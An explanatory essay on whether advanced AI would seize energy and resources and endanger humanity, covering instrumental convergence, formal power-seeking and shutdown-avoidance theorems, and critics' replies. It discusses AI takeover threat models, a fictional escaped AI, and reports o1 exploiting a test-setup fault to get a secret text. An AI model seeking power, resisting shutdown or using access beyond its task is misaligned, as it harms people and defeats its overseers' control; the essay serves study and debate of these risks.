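# Resource acquisition by advanced AI as an existential risk: energy capture, waste heat and harm as a byproduct

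## The claim that an indifferent AI could endanger humanity

Some researchers argue that a highly capable AI system could destroy humanity without aiming to, by gathering energy and materials that help with its task. Suppose an operator tells such a system to solve a hard mathematical problem. More computers would speed up the search, so the system builds them, along with power stations to run them, and keeps adding more of both. Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, and after enough building, the planet is too hot for people to live on.

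Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, suggested that a program set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, which he found by working with Anthropic's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. A famous problem can therefore be solved without a planet's worth of computers, but Minsky was worried about a system free to build whatever served its goal.

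A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, which in the opening case is solving the problem. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal, such as acquiring the computers and power stations. *Resource acquisition* means gaining control of energy, matter, computing power, money or access that can help achieve a goal. An *open-ended goal* is one that a system can always achieve a little more fully with more resources, such as computing as many digits of pi as possible. A *bounded goal* is one that a system can fully achieve with limited resources, such as computing the first thousand digits. "Solve this problem" looks bounded, so the opening case needs either a problem that stays unsolved for a very long time or a system that keeps spending resources on checking its answer. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of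 something comparably bad, such as humanity permanently losing control over its future.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early and influential statement of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. According to Omohundro, these systems will tend to model and improve themselves. They will clarify their goals by expressing them as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the system can rank outcomes), and will act roughly as a rational agent in economics does. They will protect that function from change and their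 measurements of it from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, given at a conference in March 2008 and published the following year, Omohundro (2009) named the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work). He said that having more of them helps with almost any goal, and that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on his website, explains the reasoning through his standard example, a robot that plays chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It therefore forms subgoals of getting more of both, which give it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to hurry, since resources acquired early serve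 it for longer and are then out of its rivals' reach.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea without the word "drive", which he thought suggested an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discussed are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. Later writers have tried to prove versions of the thesis as theorems.

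Bostrom's other thesis, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and does not imply wisdom. The thesis answers the objection that a system clever enough to cover the planet with power stations would also see that it shouldn't. On Bostrom's account, the system might fully understand people's reasons for objecting and still have no motive to act on them. He thought this could be true even if there are objective moral truths, because a system might plan very well but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

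The orthogonality thesis concerns which AI systems are possible, not how likely developers are to build an indifferent one. Bostrom addressed that likelihood only with a guess that a superintelligence valuing nothing except the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one valuing human welfare.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky traces the danger to orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, which is the task of giving a system the goals its makers intend. Orthogonality makes an indifferent system possible, and if developers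 have no reliable way of making a system care about people, an indifferent one also becomes a likely result of their efforts. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the danger does not depend on malice. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs that don't care about people use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

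### The argument as a chain

Getting from the two theses to a catastrophe takes six claims about some particular system:

1. Its goal leaves people out, or gives them so little weight that other things easily outweigh them.
2. Resources serve that goal.
3. It seeks them on a very large scale.
4. It is able to get them.
5. Taking or using them destroys what people need.
6. Nothing stops it.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Training might give a system enough concern for people that it would forgo a good deal of computing power for their sake. A system whose final goal is to switch itself off has little use for more energy. One with a bounded goal may stop at a single data center, and Bostrom allowed that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways of gathering resources or faces rivals of similar strength. A system may also seek a great deal of resources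 and be unable to get them. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking at ten thousand times human speed, but concedes that technology would not necessarily advance ten thousand times faster, since tests and experiments take time. Even a successful system might build where nobody lives or grows food, or off the Earth. And people might notice and shut it down, or other AI systems might get in its way.

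The argument needs all six claims, so its probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each term is the probability of one claim given the claims before it. For illustration only, six claims at 90 percent each give about 53 percent, six at 80 percent give 26 percent, and six at 50 percent give under 2 percent. A reader can therefore be fairly confident of every claim and still doubt the conclusion. However, the product can be wrong if each claim's probability is estimated without assuming the earlier claims. For example, a system that already controls a continent's electricity is presumably hard to stop, so the last probability may be close to one if the earlier claims are true.

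*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) reproduces a better-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which also has six premises. It holds that people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost by 2070; that they will have strong incentives to do so; that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans; that this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity; and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. The resource argument overlaps with Carlsmith's, but an important difference is that his agents seek power over people, while the system in the opening case seeks electricity. That system may never need to govern or defeat anyone if people fail to react in time.

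### Two routes to harm

The fifth claim, that taking or using resources destroys what people need, covers two processes. In the first, the system takes resources that people live on. It builds on farmland, blocks crops' sunlight with solar panels, and diverts water and minerals to other uses. MIRI calls this "resource extraction" and counts even the human body as usable matter. In the second, heat and pollution from the system's machines could make the Earth uninhabitable even if the system leaves people's fields and houses alone. MIRI thinks this could happen within a few months if self-replicating machinery grows exponentially, though the timing depends heavily on the growth rate and on how a planet sheds heat.

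Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a fictional scenario in which an AI both takes resources that people need and spoils their environment. As a reviewer in The Spectator recounts it, an escaped AI named Sable fills the sky with solar cells, taking sunlight until the crops fail. Its small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and their heat warms the planet until the oceans boil.

The loss of farmland and the buildup of waste heat would require different protections. A reserve of land and sunlight would protect farmland if the system left it alone, but it would not keep out heat, which spreads through the atmosphere and oceans to places the system never touched. Protecting people from heat would require a limit on the total energy the system uses on Earth, or a reason for it to do its work off Earth.

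Stairs quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) as thinking it fairly likely that data centers and power stations will before long cover the Earth's entire surface. Sutskever attributes this growth to people, who first ask a data center full of very capable AIs to build another one. His remark is therefore weak support for the claim that AI systems would seek resources on their own account, but it suggests that the Earth's surface might be covered even if they did not.

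MIRI also lists the danger that a system would remove people because they might compete with it, for instance by building a second superintelligence. In that case the harm is a step in the plan, and whether to still call it a byproduct is a question about intention.

### Doubts about the strong view

Thorstad, one of the main critics, disputes the inference that agents would pursue something because it is useful to them. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The weakest is that certain things, such as power or money, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Only the strongest claim supports a conclusion about existential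 risk, and Thorstad argues that the leading defenses do not establish it.

Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's example also involves a bank, but his robot's only goal is chess, so it has no such values to stop it. Much of the disagreement about how far a system would go is therefore about whether it would also value anything that counts against going further. A system can have somewhat wrong goals without being dangerous on this scale. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

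Thorstad also thinks current language models make the indifferent system look less likely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors in order to run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would consider Russell's plan. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a modern system would not interpret instructions as literally as the AIs in older thought experiments do. It is much weaker evidence of how such a system would act. MIRI holds that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values, and a single conversation cannot show whether it has them.

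A Lawfare reviewer judged the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals. But he thinks the claim may be less predictive than its proponents hope, because without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. In his analysis, the claim is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents MIRI is worried about.

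## Why resources are useful for most goals

The claim that resources serve a system's goal has so far rested on examples. Omohundro's robot needs money and computing power to play better chess, but one example doesn't establish how many other goals benefit from resources in the same way. Several researchers have since tried to prove the general claim. They describe an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, in a small artificial world, and then work out which actions would serve its goal best.

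### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a collection of regions. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and these actions can use up or produce resources. The agent divides its pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it sends there. Anything that makes further actions possible counts as a resource, so the pool can include technology or the means of space travel as well as energy and matter.

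When the agent stops, each region i contributes an amount of utility Uᵢ that depends only on that region's final state sᵢ. The agent's total is the sum:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if that region contributes the same amount to the total whatever happens there. It might seem that the agent would leave people in such a region alone, since nothing there matters to it. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that powerful agents would leave people alone because resources are so abundant.

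In the model, every best plan takes something from the people's region if two conditions hold. First, the agent has a way of extracting resources there that yields at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. Second, the extra resources make possible a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u, the best total the agent can get from the other regions without drawing anything from the people's region. A plan that takes nothing from the people gets at most u from the other regions, and the people's region adds the same amount either way, so such a plan cannot be best.

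The result also covers an agent that cares a little about the people's region. Let Δ be the largest difference that events there can make to the agent's total. Every best plan still involves extraction if the extra resources raise the total from the other regions by more than Δ. Suppose the agent can reach 100 elsewhere without the people's resources and 130 with them, a gain of 30. It takes them if Δ is 20. If Δ is 40, the theorem doesn't settle whether it will, which depends on how much of what the agent values the extraction would destroy.

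The same comparison shows that people would be safe if extraction used more resources than it yielded, perhaps because they could defend themselves, or if trade with them brought in more than force would. They would also be safe if the agent cared enough about their region, or if it had a bounded goal that it could fully achieve with what it already had, so that no plan was worth more than u. That last protection is weak because, if extraction uses no resources, plans that include it are as good as plans that don't, and the model doesn't determine which the agent would follow.

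Abundant resources elsewhere don't by themselves give an agent a reason to leave the Earth alone, because it can mine both the asteroids and the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that anyone who argues that abundance would protect humanity has to show that also stripping the region where people live would use more resources than it yields.

The theorem guarantees only that every best plan includes at least one resource-producing action in the people's region, and one such action could be harmless. The stronger claim, that the agent would strip the region of resources, comes from a toy example.

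### The Bit Universe

In this example, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for used-up matter. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give more weight to 1s in some regions than in others.

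Take two regions of four bits. The people's region reads 1 0 1 1, which is how they like it, and an empty region reads 0 0 0 0. Each 1 in the empty region is worth 3 to the agent. Under these rules its best plan depends as follows on how much it values a 1 in the people's region:

| Value of each 1 in the people's region | Best total if it leaves them alone | Best total overall | Their region afterwards |
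|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | X X X X |
| 1 | 9 | 12 | X X X X |
| 4 | 18 | 19 | 1 1 1 1 |

If the agent works only in the empty region, it has to burn two of the bits there to turn the other two into 1s. Burning the people's four bits gives it enough energy to turn all four bits in the empty region into 1s, and it does this even if it values the people's region slightly. Once it values their region more than the empty one, it would lose more value by burning their 1s than it would gain. It then spends energy changing their single 0 into a 1, which destroys the pattern the people wanted.

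Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general version. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the people's region has bits, an agent indifferent to the people's region burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. An agent that gives the region some weight leaves at most one 0 in it.

These results follow almost directly from the setup, in which every bit is fuel, nobody resists, and extraction uses up only the bit itself. The agent also finds the best plan every time, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede this, and claim only that a sufficiently powerful system that comes close to maximizing utility would probably also strip a region if it could figure out how. The model also lets one region affect another only through the agent's pool of resources, so it covers an agent that takes farmland and sunlight, but not one whose waste heat warms nearby fields.

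### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent's utility function has a particular form, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a result about goals in general. They used a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its full value, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient.

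The main example has eight states. The agent starts in a hallway with three exits and can't return to it after leaving. One exit leads to a shutdown state, where the agent stays forever. Another leads through an entrance to a left room with two spots. The agent can stay in one of them indefinitely but must leave the other after one step. The third exit leads through another entrance to a right room with two spots, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely.

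Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average success from there across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the maximum total discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from s under a given reward function. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent receives that reward regardless of what it does next. The factor in front converts the total over all future steps into an average per step, so the result does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

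Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. In the right room the agent can stay in whichever of two spots has the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so each spot has power 2/3. In the left room, the spot where the agent can stay has power (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is lower than in the right room because the agent can collect the other spot's reward only every second step.

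### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on every state's reward being equally random. If all the reward were in the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also compare options in a way that works for any reward function. They reassign the function's rewards to the states in every possible way and count how many of these *permutations* favor each option. They prove that if the futures open to the agent after one choice include a relabeled copy of those open after another, then at least as many permutations favor the first choice as the second. The theorem has some technical conditions, which the example meets.

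Thorstad gives the example rewards of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each spot in the left room, 1 for each spot in the right room, and 0 for the hallway and the two entrances. A patient agent can get 3 per step by shutting down, 2 by going left or 1 by going right, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s makes it go left.

These eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, a full count gives:

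| Comparison | First option better | Second option better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right room or shutdown | 1,020 | 470 | 190 |
| Left room or shutdown | 910 | 580 | 190 |
| Right room or left room | 894 | 586 | 200 |

Shutdown is better than both rooms in 321 arrangements, or about 19 percent, so "most" is a weak claim here. The theorem guarantees only that, in a comparison of two options, the one with more futures is better in at least as many arrangements as it is worse.

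An agent does not always do best by moving to the state with more power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. When rewards are random, moving to the less powerful state is optimal two times out of three. The more powerful state gives access to three final states and the other to only two of these, but the agent reaches those two sooner through the less powerful state. The fact that an optimal agent sometimes passes up power also answers the complaint that the theorem is true by definition.

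Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open and, when they maximize average reward, to avoid shutdown. They also suggest that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they describe this as an extrapolation. Their example contains no fuel or money, and no second agent that could lose anything. To prove the conjecture, someone would have to show that an agent with more resources has futures that include a copy of those it would have without them. This is plausible for an agent that finds a pile of fuel, but less clear for one that has to fight for it, because the fight might close off some of its options. According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that removing people might itself reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

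### From perfect agents to trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument still applies to them if they are *retargetable*, meaning that a change in their settings, such as the rewards used in training, can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. If his goal assigns a value of 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, he goes left. Swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes him go right. Every goal that favors death therefore has two counterparts that favor survival, and four of the six arrangements of these numbers keep him alive. In general, if each setting that leads to death has n such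 counterparts, and no two settings share a counterpart, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This result quantifies "most", which the earlier theorem did not.

A system is not retargetable if it always walks into the ghost whatever its settings, or if it is too weak to reach the alternatives. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. If they are right, the tendency to seek power would grow with ability.

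However, the prediction depends on whether the agent chooses between single moves or final outcomes. Suppose that the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If an agent picks its next move by the reward attached to that move, most settings would lead it to choose one of the other four moves and die. Most settings of an agent that plans for final outcomes would take it down the ladder, because it can reach far more outcomes that way. Turner and Tadepalli consider the planning agent both more worrying and more useful.

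Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address a different weakness: developers train systems toward the goals they want rather than picking goals at random. They consider only the goals that fit everything the agent did in training. More than one goal can fit, as the game CoinRun shows. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent might have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

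In Krakovna and Kramar's model, a trained agent enters a situation unlike anything in its training and can either shut down or continue. Its training does not determine the rewards of the states ahead, so goals that permute those rewards fit the training equally well. They prove that the agent avoids shutdown under n/(n + 1) of these goals, where n is the number of states it can reach and keep returning to often enough. With nine such states, the share is 90 percent.

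This brings the theory closer to real training but requires strong assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have picked that goal at random from those that fit. The agent must also be patient, and it must be unable to reach anything it saw in training from the new situation. No reward is negative, and the shutdown state gives its reward only once, while other states give theirs on every visit. Survival therefore has an advantage before any counting starts. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, the shutdown state keeps giving its reward forever.

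### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the same kind of counting can make a harmless fate look attractive. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep, for example. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the futures available there include a copy of those available in either room. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, at least as many permutations then favor Dreamland as favor either room.

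Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The best reply is to drop the argument from counting states but keep the conclusion about resources. A system whose goal is to store as many digits of pi as possible on real disks can store more with more computers, while going to Dreamland would not help it, however many ways of counting sheep are available there. This reasoning compares how well different plans achieve the goal, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do, and does not depend on the number of states. It also explains why Dreamland would be a poor safety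 measure. An agent would go there only if being there had enough value under its goal, and developers who could reliably give a system such a goal could probably give it a better one. However, this reply holds only for goals that resources help with, so it no longer supports a claim about "most reward functions".

### Do permutations tell us about real agents?

Thorstad's more basic objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that values shutdown above its other options will shut down. Rearrangements that would make it choose something else matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with them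 swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favor crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks that an intelligent system with decent training could likewise reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if it learned its values imperfectly.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best reply available because it involves permuting only the rewards that training left open. These alternatives are real possibilities, since the agent's behavior in training fits all of them equally well. Turner and Tadepalli's work also helps a little, because developers use the same training method for many different jobs by changing the rewards, so some permutations correspond to systems that somebody might build.

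Neither reply justifies treating the counts as probabilities. The CoinRun agent did learn a goal that its developers had not intended, which supports Krakovna and Kramar. But "run to the end of the level" is a straightforward extension of what the agent did in training, and looks nothing like a random draw from all the goals that fit that training. Thorstad is therefore right that a figure such as 90 percent is weak evidence about any particular system. The theorems do count against the assumption that a system will accept shutdown unless someone gives it a reason to resist, because an ordinary goal can supply that reason without anyone intending it.

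### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow tests the idea of a random goal by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly drawn desires, and working out what she would tend to choose if she were rational. He assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. Every world has the same average value, each value is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and the worlds' values are independent of one another.

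If Sia has just two options and makes a single choice, neither option has an advantage. Gallow finds that when she has more options and makes several choices in sequence, she tends to choose options that leave less to chance, to keep her desires unchanged, and to make choices that give her more choices later. He finds no tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

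The preference for certainty follows from averaging. An option that leads to one particular world is worth whatever value Sia places on that world, which may be very high or very low. An option that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability is worth the average of their values, and such averages vary only half as much. When there are many options, the best one usually has an extreme value, so it is more often an option whose outcome is certain.

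This makes the case of resources hard to judge. Acquiring them early may open up more choices, which is a reason to do it, but it may also make the future less predictable, which is a reason not to. Gallow wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he did not know which effect would be stronger in a given decision. When a critic objected that his models contain no actions resembling resource gathering, Gallow replied that he was proving things about every decision, not a particular one.

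Gallow's weakest assumption is that the values of different worlds are unrelated. If they are, Sia might love a world with a billion digits of pi and loathe one with a billion and one. The goals in Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples have more structure. A system that values each extra digit of pi about as much as the last also values similar worlds similarly, and almost anything that speeds up its calculations improves its prospects. Random goals with such structure might favor resources much more strongly than Gallow's do, but that would need a separate proof. Gallow has asked his critics which other way of choosing desires at random they would prefer.

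Tarsney offers a reply that requires much less information about how goals arise. He describes an agent's position as the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes 60 percent likely, with 20 percent for each of the others. With more money, it could make any of them 70 percent likely, with 15 percent for each of the others. More money is then better for the agent whichever outcome it wants. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever the new set of lotteries contains the old set and every lottery that differs only slightly from one in the old set. The agent can then take the best of its old lotteries and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The only exception is an agent that values all outcomes equally.

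Gallow had anticipated results of this type, arguing that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, its usefulness is an uninteresting tautology. Tarsney answers that his result also has consequences for behavior, because an agent for which it holds would accept a small enough risk to improve its position. But he concedes that real choices nearly always involve tradeoffs, and that treating money, energy or computing power as helpful for every possible end is an idealization. Much of the disagreement with Gallow is therefore about facts. Resources satisfy Tarsney's condition if they help with whatever a system wants and require little sacrifice, but they may not if the system can get them only by giving up other options.

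When there are tradeoffs between two positions, which one an agent prefers can depend on its goal. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it is then certain to be satisfied instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Similarly, a system that mainly wants to avoid one bad result may choose a safeguard over another power station.

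## How much a system would try to take

A system may find resources useful and still want only a few more, and it endangers humanity only if it wants a great deal. The argument therefore needs the strongest of the three claims Thorstad separates, which is that many agents would pursue resources far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He notes that people usually stop well short of this. Most pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and very few seek total control over humanity, partly because they expect to fail and partly because most would find it unappealing.

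How much of a resource an agent tries to take depends on how much it values one more unit compared with the effort, the risk of getting caught and the damage to other things it values. Thorstad values fairness as well as money, and for him the damage a bank robbery would do to fairness outweighs the money he would gain.

### Where a system would stop

Suppose a system acquires energy one unit at a time and stops when the next unit is worth less to it than what it would have to give up to get it. The numbers below are illustrative.

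Suppose a system with a bounded goal has to do a calculation that takes ten units of energy and is worth 50 points if the answer is right. If the system is certain of its answer, it stops at ten units. If there is a 10 percent chance of an error, it can gain up to 5 points by checking. Suppose each check takes one unit of energy and halves the remaining chance of error. The first check is worth 2.5 points, the second 1.25 and the third 0.625. If the system loses 1 point for each unit it uses, it stops after two checks, having used twelve units.

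With a discounted goal, later results count for less. Suppose each source of energy yields 1 point a year indefinitely, but the system uses the nearest sources first, so the nth starts producing only after n years. With a discount rate γ, that source is worth γⁿ / (1 − γ) points today. If γ is 0.9, the 21st source is worth 1.09 points and the 22nd is worth 0.98, so a system that takes only sources worth at least 1 point stops at 21.

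With an open-ended goal, more energy always helps a little. If the nth unit is worth 100/n points, the 100th is worth exactly its cost of 1 point, and the system stops there. The picture changes if energy becomes a thousand times cheaper:

| Goal | Units taken at a cost of 1 point each | Units taken at a cost of 0.001 points each |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with checking | 12 | 22 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 21 | 87 |
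| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 458 | 1,145 |
| Open-ended | 100 | 100,000 |

When energy is expensive, the system with the open-ended goal takes less than a patient system with a discounted goal. When energy is cheap, it takes far more than any of the others. A highly capable system could presumably get energy cheaply, so its kind of goal would matter a great deal. The amount a system with a bounded goal takes also depends on how quickly checking removes doubt. If successive checks cut the chance of error to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original value, the system would take 80 units at the lower cost instead of 22.

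A system that places some value on humanity might also see a very large downside to taking over the Earth. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could lead it to take over anyway. In *catastrophic underweighting*, it considers disempowering humanity much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so strongly that what it could feasibly achieve outweighs the harm. An open-ended goal does not by itself lead to swamping. Suppose the system counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 10,000 points. With the open-ended goal in the table, it would need more than 10⁴³ units of energy to make up for that loss, because each unit adds less than the one before. If every unit were worth 2 points, it would need only 5,000. Thorstad accepts that training will often produce somewhat wrong goals, but he sees no good argument that they would be wrong to this degree.

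### The case for "going hard"

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that at least some superintelligence would take all it could. He starts from training, in which developers give models difficult problems and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. In his view, this taught OpenAI's model o1 to notice mistakes, back up and try another approach, which are parts of what he calls "going hard". In one security test, o1 had to break into a program to find a secret text, but the program failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model found another fault that let it start the program itself, and had the program print the text.

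Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pawns tenaciously without feeling anything about them. It defends them as a result of a general search for winning moves. Someone could build a version that gives away a pawn or two when a win is certain, but that version would not be simpler.

There is good empirical evidence for this step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks often kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. It is less clear how much persistence a given problem requires. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease. They are less sure about cancer, and think curing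 aging would take a dogged, strategic system.

However, a system can be persistent without trying to acquire more resources. Stockfish defends every pawn but never tries to get a faster computer, because its search covers only moves on the board. The o1 case is more worrying because the model used parts of the test system outside its task, although it did so to get one answer.

Yudkowsky then argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some startup would continue. Competition makes this plausible as a claim about the market, but customers also pay for computing power, so a system that used a whole data center to answer a question worth a few dollars would fail commercially too. The market therefore favors systems that keep working for as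 long as the result is worth the bill. Developers thus have a reason to limit what a system uses, but the limit works only while they control its budget.

### One open-ended goal among many

Yudkowsky also expects training to produce a jumble of goals. If there are a hundred, he thinks the system could probably always achieve at least one a little better by using more energy. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the reasoning in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A diver short of air will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen do not keep stockpiling it. Many of those people would still keep improving the world as long as they saw easy ways to do so. Their desires as a whole are therefore insatiable, even though their desire for oxygen can be satisfied.

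This is correct if the goals simply add up. If each of a hundred goals independently had a 2 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 87 percent. But the mix might also include goals that count against expansion, as Thorstad's concern for fairness does. If each goal independently had a 2 percent chance of being a strong objection to harming people, the chance of at least one such objection would also be 87 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that open-ended goals are more likely, since many kinds of goals can be open-ended, while a concern for people is quite specific. Nobody has measured either probability. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that some unintended preferences an AI might develop would take little to satisfy, and suggests that developers consider satisfying them. This might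 remove some motives for conflict, but it would not help with a preference that is never satisfied.

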